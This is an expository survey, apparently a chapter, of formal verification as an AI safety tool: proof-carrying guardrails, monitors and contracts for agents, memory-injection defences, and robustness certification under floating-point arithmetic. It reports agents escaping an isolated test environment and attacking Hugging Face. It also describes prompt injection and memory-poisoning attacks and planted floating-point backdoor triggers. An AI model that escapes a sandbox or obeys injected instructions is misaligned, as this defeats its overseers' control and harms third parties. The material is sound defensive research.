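Co-author Steve Omohundro stresses that the plan does not depend on trustworthy AI, because people can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. His example is Metamath, a proof system with rules so simple that a 350-line Python program can check its 40,000 or so theorems in a few seconds. People would have to make sure that this program is correct, but they could then accept designs and software from any AI system, as long as each came with a proof. Omohundro would use such proofs to put guardrails around dangerous technology,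 such as DNA synthesis machines and military drones. He expects the first rules to be machine-checkable versions of rules that people already follow, for example in biohazard laboratories.

Alpöge's Lean library supports Omohundro's argument about proofs, since people could check all 17 million lines by machine without reading them. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture shows that one checker is not enough. But Omohundro's argument covers only the proof. If the untrusted AI also writes the specification, people have to read and judge that specification themselves, and some readers who like his plan expect to need AI for this task.

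### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that anyone can model enough of the world to prove that an AI system is safe. For example, a DNA synthesis machine should never make anything that could start a pandemic. Proving that a machine obeys this rule would require a formula that separates dangerous sequences from harmless ones, and nobody has one. Whether a sequence is dangerous depends on how molecules behave in the human body and how infections spread. Someone could prove that a machine refuses every sequence on a fixed list of known pathogens, but the machine could still make a new pathogen without violating that specification.

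One reply is that a model can leave a lot out if it errs on the side of caution. For example, the machine could make only sequences on an approved list. Proving that it does so requires no biology, but the restriction would block much harmless research, and people would still have to decide what goes on the list. Another reply is to compare the model's predictions with measurements while the system runs, and to switch to a simple backup when they differ. This helps with errors that show up gradually, but not if the first visible error is the disaster.

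Critics also doubt that anyone can state harm precisely. No formal definition of "harm" is generally accepted, and a capable system pursuing a target will tend to exploit flaws in the target's definition. For an agent rewarded for keeping the gate's total low, renting servers through the cloud account is a good strategy. Supporters can reply that experts in some fields already write precise requirements. At NASA, experts wrote safety requirements for spacecraft in a standard template, and researchers designed a logic that could express them. This reply works well for spacecraft and payment limits but is weak for an AI system that gives advice or negotiates.

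Some people who apply formal methods to AI have concluded that the aim should be narrower. They want to verify the software around the model, rather than formalise human values or prove a trained model correct. This software includes interfaces that let an AI system act only if it proves that its action meets a specification. They treat proof as one of several layers of defence, because an attacker can use side channels, such as timing, that the specification leaves out. The editor of a newsletter about Guaranteed Safe AI has renamed it to fit this narrower aim. Omohundro would still rather close the gap between the specification and the world.

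By late 2026 the three parts of the programme had advanced very unevenly. AI systems can now produce enormous proofs and computers can check them within hours, so the verifier works well for mathematics. World models and specifications have had no comparable success. The 2026 claims about AI agents discussed below rest on proofs about a small piece of software around the model and on assumptions about the rest of the world.

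### Where a proof moves the risk

Kang and Kim offer a general account of what is left over after a proof of safety. They write Viol(P, x, s) for "program P, run on input x for s steps, has violated the specification". The program is safe if

∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s)

that is, if no input and no number of steps leads to a violation. An attacker needs only one pair (x, s), and can confirm it by running the program. A defender has to exclude every pair, which no finite list of passed tests can do. They also prove that this holds however clever the search for attacks is. Any automatic rule for giving up the search will declare "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs. The remaining option is a proof, usually by an invariant like the one for the payment gate.

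A passing proof guarantees that the deployed system is safe only if four other conditions hold. The verifier must accept only real proofs, the logic must be consistent, the mathematical definitions must capture what people mean by safety, and the formal model must match the deployed system. The proof relies on these conditions but doesn't establish them, so Kang and Kim describe the risk as having moved to them.

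Their argument about the logic shows why consistency is enough. Suppose Lean proved that the gate never exceeds its limit, but some list of requests did push it over. Running the gate on that list is a finite calculation, so Lean could also prove that the list pushes the gate over its limit, which contradicts the theorem. If the logic is consistent, there is no such list. This reasoning applies only to violations that Lean can calculate, so it doesn't protect the earlier theorem about `paidOut`, the undefined function for what the bank pays out, because Lean cannot calculate the bank's fees.

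Kang and Kim consider the match between model and deployed system to be the condition special to security. They call this link a schema, meaning the rules that fix which real channel or event each symbol stands for. Mathematicians' proofs all share the other three conditions, but they need no schema because they don't describe deployed systems. In security, an attacker can test the schema on every deployed system.

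Kang and Kim's example is the OpenAI incident of July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks in an isolated environment, and they escaped through the package registry, the component that fetched software for them from the internet. About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment assuming that the registry could only fetch packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim point out that a proof based on the same assumption would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

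Kang and Kim treat assurance as all or nothing, since they count a statement as assured only when someone has proved it. By that standard, nobody could ever be assured that a model matches a deployed system, however carefully they tested it. But an engineer who has tested every known path out of a sandbox surely has more reason for confidence than one who has tested none. The word "moves" can also mislead if readers take it to mean that the amount of risk stays the same. A proof about the gate eliminates errors in the gate's logic, and it relies on the consistency of Lean's logic, which was a shared assumption long before anyone wrote the gate. Kang and Kim accept this and call what verification offers "a great deal".

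### What went wrong in ordinary verified software

These leftover conditions often fail in verified software unrelated to AI. In a 2017 study, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers. All three systems had machine-checked proofs, and none of the bugs was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the code connecting the verified part to the network, the disk and other unverified software, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The systems were research prototypes and the sample is small, but 14 of the 16 bugs fall into the two gaps that the payment gate illustrates.

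seL4 has been through far more scrutiny than those prototypes, and its developers publish what their proofs assume. About 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors must be correct, and so must about 1,200 lines that start the system. The proof also assumes that only the processor and its memory-management unit access memory directly. Many devices, such as network cards, can do so too, and a faulty driver for one of them could make it overwrite the operating-system kernel. The developers therefore require anyone who uses such a device to verify its driver as well.

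A weaker assumption is that memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs. The developers justify it by proving a set of conditions, but the proof assistant does not ensure that the set is complete, so users have to trust that the developers thought of everything. The proof that secrets do not leak also assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can flow. This is known to be false because the model leaves out timing. The theorem is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model.

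The developers also consider it unlikely that Isabelle wrongly accepted their proof, and they advise anyone who worries about the proof to worry about the assumptions instead. For a proof written by honest people, this advice is consistent with what Fonseca and colleagues found, but the kernel bugs of 2026 slightly weaken it where an AI system writes the proof.

A test of lean-zip in April 2026 gave a similar result for Lean. Lean-zip is a file compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. A researcher removed the theorems and documentation from a copy of the code and had a Claude agent attack it over a weekend. The agent used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. In more than 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code and two bugs outside it.

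One flaw was in the part that reads archive files, which had no specification, and a crafted file could use it to stop the program from working. A theorem about compressing and then decompressing covers only files that the compressor made, but an attacker can send any file. Because this part had no proof, its users also had to trust Lean's elaborator to translate the source text correctly. Carneiro lists this translation among the things to trust when nobody has proved a program correct.

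The other bug, in Lean's runtime, was a heap buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. It affected every version of Lean up to then. The proofs about lean-zip relied on the runtime being correct.

When bumbledraven (2026) shared these findings on the forum Hacker News as *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, one commenter called the title misleading because the verified code contained no bug. The commenter is right about what the theorem covered, but anyone who installs the program also gets the parser and the runtime, and an attacker can exploit either. The proofs are also not the only reason no bug was found in the verified code, since the Lean language itself prevents most memory errors.

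### A contract for a hacking agent

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) describes a system like the payment gate, but larger. A security firm sends an AI agent to attack a client's websites and find their weaknesses. The client's letter permits tests of all subdomains of example.com, using only the web request types GET and HEAD, which normally read data without changing it. The agent may send at most 10,000 requests, and its findings may go only to the firm's dashboard.

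An alignment contract turns such a letter into five tests for each action. The target must be in scope, the type of action must be on the allowed list and not on the forbidden one, the budgets must hold, and any declared disclosure must go to a permitted destination. For a resource r with budget B(r), the budget test for a new event e after events e₁, …, eₙ is

cost(e) + cost(e₁) + … + cost(eₙ) ≤ B(r)

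which is the test s + a ≤ 200 in a general form. A monitor lets an action through if it passes all five tests and blocks it otherwise. The main theorem, which Lean has checked, is that for any finite list of proposed actions, the list that gets through satisfies the contract. The proof is the same kind of induction as for the gate.

The theorem makes no assumption about the language model. Suppose a page on the client's site contains a hidden instruction for the agent to send its findings to evil.com. The agent may obey, but the monitor blocks the request because evil.com is out of scope. David and colleagues can therefore leave the model out of the trusted base. They include the monitor's code, the points at which it intercepts actions, and the contract. Elsewhere, they add Lean's kernel and the definitions behind the theorem.

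The theorem applies to a real deployment only under the Effect Observability Assumption, which requires whoever runs the system to ensure three things that Lean does not check. Every relevant action must produce a correct event, every event must reach the monitor before the action happens, and the event must declare every disclosure the firm wants to control.

The first duty is difficult to meet for web requests. A monitor inside the operating system can detect that the agent is connecting to a server, but encryption hides whether the request is a GET, which is allowed, or a POST, which is not. David and colleagues therefore require the monitor to sit in a browser, proxy or similar component that can read the request before it is encrypted. An agent that can start its own programs might bypass that component, so the operator has to close every other route to the network. In July 2026, the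 OpenAI agents found a route that the operator had left open.

The contract can also differ from what the client means by it. The event records the server, the type of request and its size, but not the rest of the web address or the content. If the client's site is badly built, it might delete a customer's account whenever someone opens a certain address. The contract permits the agent to open that address with a GET request to a server in scope, though the client would hardly call that safe. David and colleagues explicitly exclude the content of requests, hidden messages and timing from the guarantee. The core contract also cannot restrict testing to certain days.

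David and colleagues mark every claim that has a counterpart in Lean, but the marked claims differ greatly in strength. One theorem states that a monitor can enforce a behaviour if and only if a certain pair of conditions holds. It assumes both directions of this equivalence, so the assumptions already contain the conclusion. Another theorem, about agents that change their own structure while running, assumes that every safe structure obeys the contract and concludes that the final structure does. A more concrete version represents complete interception as a flag that is either true or false. David and colleagues call the general versions schemas and list their assumptions, but a reader who only counted the marks would overestimate what Lean has established. An axiom audit would not correct that impression, because the assumptions are hypotheses of the theorems, not axioms.

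The paper presents the theory but no working monitor or measurements. It is therefore an open question whether an operator can fulfil the three duties for a real security agent.

### Memories that need approval

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system as well as proofs. The system addresses a delayed attack on agents that keep notes between sessions, in which a web page plants an instruction in the agent's memory that takes effect weeks later. PerMIT hides everything from outside sources behind opaque labels. The agent can pass a label along, but a gate operated by a person or another language model must approve the content before the agent can read it or send it to a tool.

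Two theorems describe the protection. Under Action Integrity, every value that reaches a sensitive tool, such as one that makes payments, is either something the user typed or something the user approved, character for character, for that tool. Under Reasoning Integrity, if the gate displays the same things and receives the same decisions in two runs, the agent behaves identically in both, no matter how their hidden memories differ. Hidden content can therefore influence the agent only through what the gate displays.

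Jiang and colleagues give an exceptionally clear account of what supports each part of their claim, as the table shows.

| Part of the claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Both theorems for a single user, without batches of approvals | Lean's kernel |
| Approving several values at once | Lean's kernel for a separate layer; a paper proof for joining it to the rest |
| Approvals that remain valid after a tool call is aborted | Paper proof |
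| Eight example scenarios and a comparison with a weaker design | Lean's evaluator, which runs them during the build |
| Memory shared between users, with its probability bounds | Paper proofs and simulations |
| The Lean model matches the design on paper | A written comparison with ten listed differences |
| The gate's decisions are right | Assumption |

The main theorems depend only on the axioms `propext` and `Quot.sound`. The scenarios rely on the evaluator, but they serve as tests and add no axiom to any theorem. Jiang and colleagues note that a build containing `sorry` produces only a warning, so they rely on the axiom report to show that the proofs are complete. David and colleagues name a successful build as the intended check, but this would not reveal an added axiom. The PerMIT Lean files are planned for release when the paper is published, so until then readers who want to repeat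 the audit have to ask for them.

Of the ten differences between the Lean model and the paper, two make the checked theorems stronger, and the one about aborted calls makes them weaker. If a user approves two values and rejects a third, the tool call fails, but under PerMIT's rules the two approvals still count for later calls. The Lean model discards them, so Lean has not checked a case that will be common in practice.

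Writing the model in Lean also exposed mistakes in the design. In an earlier version, approving a stored item changed its label in place, so the agent could see an identifier that depended on how many items an attacker had planted. PerMIT now makes a fresh copy with an identifier from a separate sequence. The earlier version also notified the agent when someone had pasted content into the system, revealing a fact that an attacker could control. These repairs are a good argument for formal proof, even for readers who doubt that the final theorem covers enough.

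The theorem allows harm that most users would not expect. Suppose a user approves a payment of £20 to Anna on Monday and one of £150 to Ben on Tuesday. The names and amounts are now all approved for the payment tool, so on Wednesday the agent can pay Anna £150 without asking. Action Integrity holds, because the user approved each value for that tool. Jiang and colleagues state that an approval is not tied to a task, a time or the other values in the same call. Having users approve whole payments would be closer to what they mean, but it would require a new model and more approvals.

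The guarantee also depends on the decisions made at the gate. In tests on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark for delayed memory attacks, Jiang and colleagues observed no successful attack when the agent's own model or a small verifier model made these decisions. That is encouraging evidence about those attacks, but the theorem assumes that whoever approves a value intends it. An attacker who can persuade the verifier model could therefore succeed even if the proof is correct.

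### Which definitions does a person have to read?

OathTech's *lean-tcb* makes part of this review easier by computing which declarations a person must review to know what a Lean theorem claims. It starts from the theorem's statement and follows the definitions that give it meaning, then the definitions behind those. It leaves out lemmas and other material that only the proof uses, because the kernel checks them. Appel and colleagues drew the same distinction by hand in 2003, when they counted the definitions behind their safety theorem as trusted code.

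OathTech illustrates the need with prime numbers. If a definition of "prime" mistakenly includes 1, a proof that 2 is prime is valid but meaningless. The proof would pass an axiom audit, but the tool would put the definition on the reader's list.

For `step_le`, the list should include `step` and the library's definitions of natural numbers, addition and "≤". For the file that made 1 + 0 = 0 provable, the list should also include the line that turned "+" into multiplication, since the theorem's meaning depends on it. The tool can also show when an edit changes what a theorem depends on. That would help a team whose payment gate has grown over several years, because a harmless-looking change to a shared definition can change the meaning of a safety theorem that nobody has reread.

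The tool selects what to read, but a person still has to judge it. For the British gate, every definition on the list would be correct. The reader would see that `step` takes a natural number, but not that the payment service sends pounds, and the cloud account would not appear on the list. To find such problems, a reviewer needs a second list, like those that seL4's developers and Jiang et al. wrote by hand, and has to compare it with the running system.

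## What is trusted when the verified object is a neural network?

The payment gate follows a rule that people wrote and can read, but a neural network's behaviour comes from thousands or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusted until the outputs looked right. Nobody can write down what "correct" means for every possible image, so people who verify networks rarely try to prove that the outputs are correct and instead prove narrower properties.

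### Local robustness

Suppose the company adds a network N that looks at scanned invoices and labels each one "genuine" or "fraudulent". The network calculates a score for each label and picks the label with the higher score. It is locally robust at an invoice x, for a distance ε, if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, label(N(x′)) = label(N(x))

Here ‖x′ − x‖ measures how much the pixels of x′ differ from those of x, for example as the largest change in any one pixel. The property is useful because attackers can often flip a network's label with changes too small for people to notice.

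Local robustness covers very little of AI safety. A proof for one invoice does not cover the next, and a forger can change a whole paragraph, which moves x far beyond any ε that a verifier can handle. The network's label for x may also be wrong. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports results for a network that sorts small photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. A check in exact arithmetic certifies 46 per cent of the test photographs as robust, but only 36 per cent are both certified and correctly labelled. About one photograph in ten is therefore certified but mislabelled, and small changes provably cannot correct the network's answer.

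### How a verifier bounds the scores

A verifier cannot try every x′, so it pushes whole ranges of values through the network. Take a toy network with one input x, the brightness of a single pixel, and two neurons:

a = ReLU(2x − 1), b = ReLU(x)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves others unchanged. The score for "genuine" is 3a and for "fraudulent" is 2b, so the label is "genuine" as long as the margin 3a − 2b is positive. At x = 1 the margin is 1. With ε = 0.1, x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so a is at least 0.8 and b is at most 1.1. The margin is therefore at least 3 × 0.8 − 2 × 1.1 = 0.2, which proves robustness. This method is called interval bound propagation.

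With ε = 0.2, the same method fails. It finds that a can be as low as 0.6 and b as high as 1.2, which gives a lower bound of −0.6 on the margin. But a and b both increase with x, so they can't take those values at the same time. The margin on this range equals 4x − 3, which is never below 0.2, so the network is robust. More precise methods, such as the CROWN family, carry formulas in x through the network as well as ranges. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 30 properties of networks that read handwritten digits. Interval propagation proved none of them, a CROWN method proved 6, and an external program with better-tuned formulas found bounds for 13.

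Some verifiers also split the problem into cases, one for each way the neurons can switch on or off, and pass the cases to a solver. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. Anyone can confirm a report that a network is *not* robust by running the network on the counterexample x′ that the verifier supplies. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that proving safety is harder and needs a more complicated proof. Without a proof to check, a user who accepts the answer "robust" trusts the verifier's code, any solver it calls, and the arithmetic of both.

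The user also trusts that the deployed network computes the function that the verifier analysed. Engineers usually train a network in one program, such as PyTorch, and export it to an exchange format that the verifier reads. If the two versions differ, the proof may apply to a network that isn't the one deployed. George and colleagues describe how such differences can arise. An export tool may record only the operations of one run and miss the branches that the run did not take. The two versions may also treat the edges of an image differently.

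### Why the order of additions matters

Even a perfect export leaves a difference in arithmetic. Verifiers usually analyse a network of real numbers, while computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits. From 2^53 upwards, neighbouring numbers are 2 apart, so 2^53 + 1 lies halfway between two of them and rounds to 2^53. Therefore

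(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0

(2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1

In real arithmetic, both results are 1. A neuron may add up thousands of products, and a graphics chip (GPU) splits such a sum among many parallel threads. The order of the additions depends on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that even repeated runs on the same GPU can give slightly different outputs.

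Careful verifiers account for their own rounding, but not for the deployed network's. They round lower bounds down and upper bounds up so that the range always contains the exact real-number result, but the deployed network doesn't produce that result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls such a verifier "theoretically sound", and calls a verifier "practically sound" only if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can give. Calculating with exact fractions doesn't make a verifier practically sound, because the proof would still be about the real-number network.

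### Networks that change with the machine

To show that the gap matters, Szász and colleagues built networks that behave well in some computing environments and badly in others. One of their triggers is a neuron that adds 512 ones, then 2^53, then −2^53. The sum is 512 when computed from left to right, but 0 if a chip starts with 2^53, because rounding then removes each 1. No rounding occurs in a verifier that adds from left to right, so its range contains only 512.

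They attached such triggers to a network that reads handwritten digits, so that an unexpected sum changed the predicted digit. The network's accuracy was 98.11 per cent normally and 0.11 per cent when a trigger fired. They ran the order-based versions in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. They then tested eight well-known verifiers, in ten configurations, on every network.

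| Trigger | Where it fired | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format (single or double precision) | Whenever the network ran in the targeted format | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest (the 512 ones) | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

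With the easiest order trigger, the network running in PyTorch on a GPU misclassified almost every digit when it received images one at a time, but classified almost every digit correctly when it received ten at once. A company that tested the network on batches and deployed it on single images would miss these errors in testing.

The last row is weaker evidence of danger than it looks, because the trigger never fired. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should catch it anyway, since it is hard to list every order that a complex environment might use. The first row is more worrying, because a company may well verify a network in one number format and run it in a shorter one to save time. But in every case someone had to plant the trigger, so a company that trains its own network faces less risk than one that downloads its weights from a stranger or lets an untrusted AI system produce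 them.

The paper proves that interval propagation is practically sound in a deterministic environment if the verifier uses the same order of operations, number format and rounding as the deployed network. Few verifiers have that much information about the machine, and the paper does not offer a practically sound one.

### Verifying the code that runs

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. General-purpose software verifiers can already reason about floating-point arithmetic in C. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 small C programs with known answers. The programs range from single mathematical functions to whole networks.

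The function SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows if x is a real number. In single precision, however, it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for a slightly larger x. A proof about real numbers that relies on SoftSign never decreasing would therefore not carry over to the program, even if no one attacks it.

Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, 11 per cent of the results were correct, 3 per cent were wrong and the rest were inconclusive. Of the 1,018 definite answers, 225 (22 per cent) were wrong, and most of these were false alarms about safe programs. Only 10 of the 265 "safe" answers were wrong, all from one tool, PeSCo.

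The tools did best on single layers. Of the 331 questions about networks from a verification competition, which have 64 to 512 neurons, one of the eight tools solved 80 and the other seven solved none.

A fault in a verifier's code can go unnoticed for a long time. Manino and colleagues, who all help to develop the verifier ESBMC, ran its older versions on the same programs. In 2022 and 2023, a mistake in one of its algorithms caused it to give many wrong "safe" answers, and nobody noticed until an earlier version of the benchmark appeared. The number of wrong answers then fell from 295 to none in 2024, rose to ten in 2025 and returned to none in 2026.

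### A verified certifier and its blind spot

If verifiers contain mistakes, one remedy is to prove a verifier correct. That is realistic for a method with very little code, and Murray describes a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that uses one. It relies on a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L·d. If m(x) is the margin at x, the network is robust at x whenever

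m(x) > L·ε

For the toy network, L is 4 and m(1) is 1, so the check succeeds at x = 1 for every ε below 0.25. In a real network, the certifier computes L once from the weights, and checking each input then takes milliseconds.

Tobler and colleagues formally verified their certifier, which avoids rounding by calculating with exact fractions. They acknowledged that its answers hold only if the network also runs in exact real arithmetic. L usually overstates how fast the margin can change, and this overestimate might be large enough to absorb the network's rounding errors.

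For each of three image networks, Murray's search found pairs of inputs that the certifier declared safe but the running network labelled differently. The inputs in each pair were only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ apart. At the distances people normally use, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, the search found no failures among the certified test images.

Murray then tampered with the digit network's weights, adding 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing. In single precision, neighbouring numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes the fine detail, just as double precision loses the 1 in 2^53 + 1. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at distance 0.3. For 24 of them, the search found another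 image within that distance that the network labelled differently. After similar tampering, the search refuted 204 certificates for a network that recognises clothing and 370 for the CIFAR-10 network.

The repair cannot be a larger L, because the floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant: rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's check subtracts the rounding separately:

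m̂(x) − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

Here m̂(x) is the margin that the running network produces, E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E₂ bounds it at every x′ within ε of x. The running network's margin at x′ is at most E₂ below the real-number margin at x′, which is at most L·ε below the real-number margin at x, which is at most E₁ below m̂(x). If the left side of the formula is positive, the running network's margin at x′ is also positive, and the label stays the same. For the toy network with ε = 0.2, the check succeeds if E₁ + E₂ is less than 0.2.

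The certifier finds E₁ and E₂ by working through the layers. Each layer can magnify the error it receives and adds some of its own. The certifier also checks that no number becomes too large for the format. The error bound holds for any order of additions within a neuron, so it covers the problem with 2^53. However, the machine-checked version of the proof assumes one fixed order.

The new certifier rejected every counterexample and certified nothing on the tampered networks. Using it reduced the share of certified images only from 95.7 to 95.5 per cent for handwritten digits, but from 46.1 to 18.9 per cent for CIFAR-10. Comparing the network with a double-precision run before deployment raised the CIFAR-10 share to 33.0 per cent. In 16-bit arithmetic, the certifier did not certify anything.

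Rocq checked Murray's theory, which adds a few axioms about standard properties of matrices. But the program that issues the certificates is about 2,000 lines of Python and has not been proved correct. Murray tested its real-arithmetic part against the verified certifier, and the outputs matched exactly on all three image networks. A user can therefore choose between verified code that makes a wrong assumption about the network and unverified code that makes a better assumption. AI tools helped write the proofs and the Python program, and Murray audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements.

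### Certificates for a small checker

Most verifiers are far too large to prove correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* calls direct verification of a mature one "close to infeasible". The alternative is to check a certificate for each answer, as `bv_decide` does with a SAT solver's refutation.

For the toy network with ε = 0.2, a violation would need an x with x ≥ 0.8 and 4x − 3 ≤ 0. Multiplying the first condition by 4 gives 4x ≥ 3.2, and the second is equivalent to 4x ≤ 3. These cannot both hold, so there is no violation. The certificate consists of the two multipliers, 4 and 1. A solver may need a long time to find such multipliers for a real network, but a checker only has to multiply, add and compare.

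The checker's arithmetic still matters. Marabou, a widely used verifier, has a checker for its proofs, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that it is written in C++ and uses floating-point numbers. Rounding could therefore cause it to accept a wrong proof. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates made of fractions, which a checker can verify exactly. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports that researchers have built a first checker with its own correctness proof.

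Size is a harder problem, because thirty neurons that can each be on or off allow more than a billion combinations, and a certificate has to individually rule out every combination that the verifier could not exclude in bulk. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a method that removes unused proof steps. The method shrank proofs by 37 to 82 per cent on average and cut checking time by 30 to 88 per cent, but the verifier took 7 to 20 per cent longer.

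Certificates remove the verifier and its solver from the trusted base. They do not help with the networks of Szász and colleagues, because even a correct certificate for the real-number network does not cover the order in which a chip adds numbers.

### Networks and floating-point numbers in Lean

TorchLean, built by George and colleagues, addresses the export problem by letting a developer define a network once in Lean and use that definition to train, run and verify it. Outside programs may propose bounds, but these count only after a checker in Lean confirms them. For a very simple digit classifier with 64 inputs and a single layer, the checker certified 318 of 360 test images.

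George and colleagues list what remains trusted, including the code for graphics chips and Lean's built-in floating-point numbers. In the test with 30 properties, the Lean program calculated its bounds with these built-in numbers, which Lean's kernel could not evaluate at the time. "Lean-verified" there means that a compiled Lean program did the check, not that the kernel accepted a proof of each bound. They also wrote their own bit-by-bit definition of single-precision arithmetic, which proofs can use. One step in the design of a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds with this definition, about 80,000 times as long as the 0.015 seconds it took in Python.

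In August 2026, Lean changed the built-in numbers themselves. Until then, its types `Float` (double precision) and `Float32` (single precision) were opaque, so the logic contained no information about what adding two of them gives. An author who wanted to prove even a simple fact about a floating-point sum had to use native evaluation and accept its axiom. Version 4.33.0 defines both types through models, `Float.Model` and `Float32.Model`, which specify arithmetic, comparison and conversion. The release notes include this example:

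```lean
example : 0.1 + 0.2 != 0.3 := rfl
```

The kernel evaluates both sides by the rules of the logic and finds that they differ, so the proof needs no compiled code. The two sums with 2^53 should be provable the same way. The release also lets the kernel evaluate `Fin.foldl`, the function that had kept Ramos and Soria's matrix calculations out of the kernel. This is useful for networks too, because a neuron's sum is computed by the same kind of loop.

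The hardware remains in the trusted base even with the models, because compiled programs still use the processor's own floating-point instructions. Lean's developers compared these instructions with the models on a standard set of test cases but did not prove that the two agree. If they disagreed anywhere, native evaluation could now prove a contradiction, which was not possible when the logic did not specify the results. A Lean definition of a neuron also fixes one order of additions, and a graphics chip may use another.

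Authors also have to choose the right kind of equality, because a safety theorem stated with the wrong one could be true and still miss the case that matters. In Lean, `=` between two floating-point numbers now compares their bits, while `==` follows the usual floating-point rules. Zero and negative zero are therefore different under `=` but equal under `==`, and the special value "not a number" equals itself only under `=`.

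The models make individual calculations provable, but they are deliberately not a full library. A theorem about every input within ε needs general facts about rounding, like those behind Murray's bound, and someone still has to connect those facts to Lean's types.

### How large are the verified networks?

The largest network in NeuroCodeBench 2.0 has 170,000 parameters, and Murray's smallest has 216,000. Methods that ignore rounding in the deployed network can handle much larger networks. Manino and colleagues put the limit for leading robustness verifiers at a few million neurons, and Murray cites Lipschitz-based certification of networks with a billion parameters.

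The companies behind the most capable AI models mostly keep the models' sizes secret, but Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly six million times as many as the largest network in NeuroCodeBench 2.0. Besides their size, language models are hard to verify because local robustness suits them badly. Changing one word of a request can reverse its meaning, so the label should sometimes change, and no single distance ε separates harmless edits from important ones.

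For models of several billion parameters, researchers have made more progress on a different question, whether a machine ran the network it was supposed to run. Yao and colleagues let anyone challenge a result by repeating the calculation. If the two results differ by more than rounding should cause, the parties narrow the dispute to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication, and check only that. On Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters, the method added 0.3 per cent to the running time when nobody raised a challenge.

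The check needs a limit on acceptable rounding. Up to 2.4 per cent of simulated attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded when the limits were derived from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. None succeeded with limits measured on four types of GPU, which were 100 to 1,000 times tighter for language models. The tighter limits add two assumptions to the trusted base, that the measurements are representative and that most voters are honest when a dispute reaches a vote.
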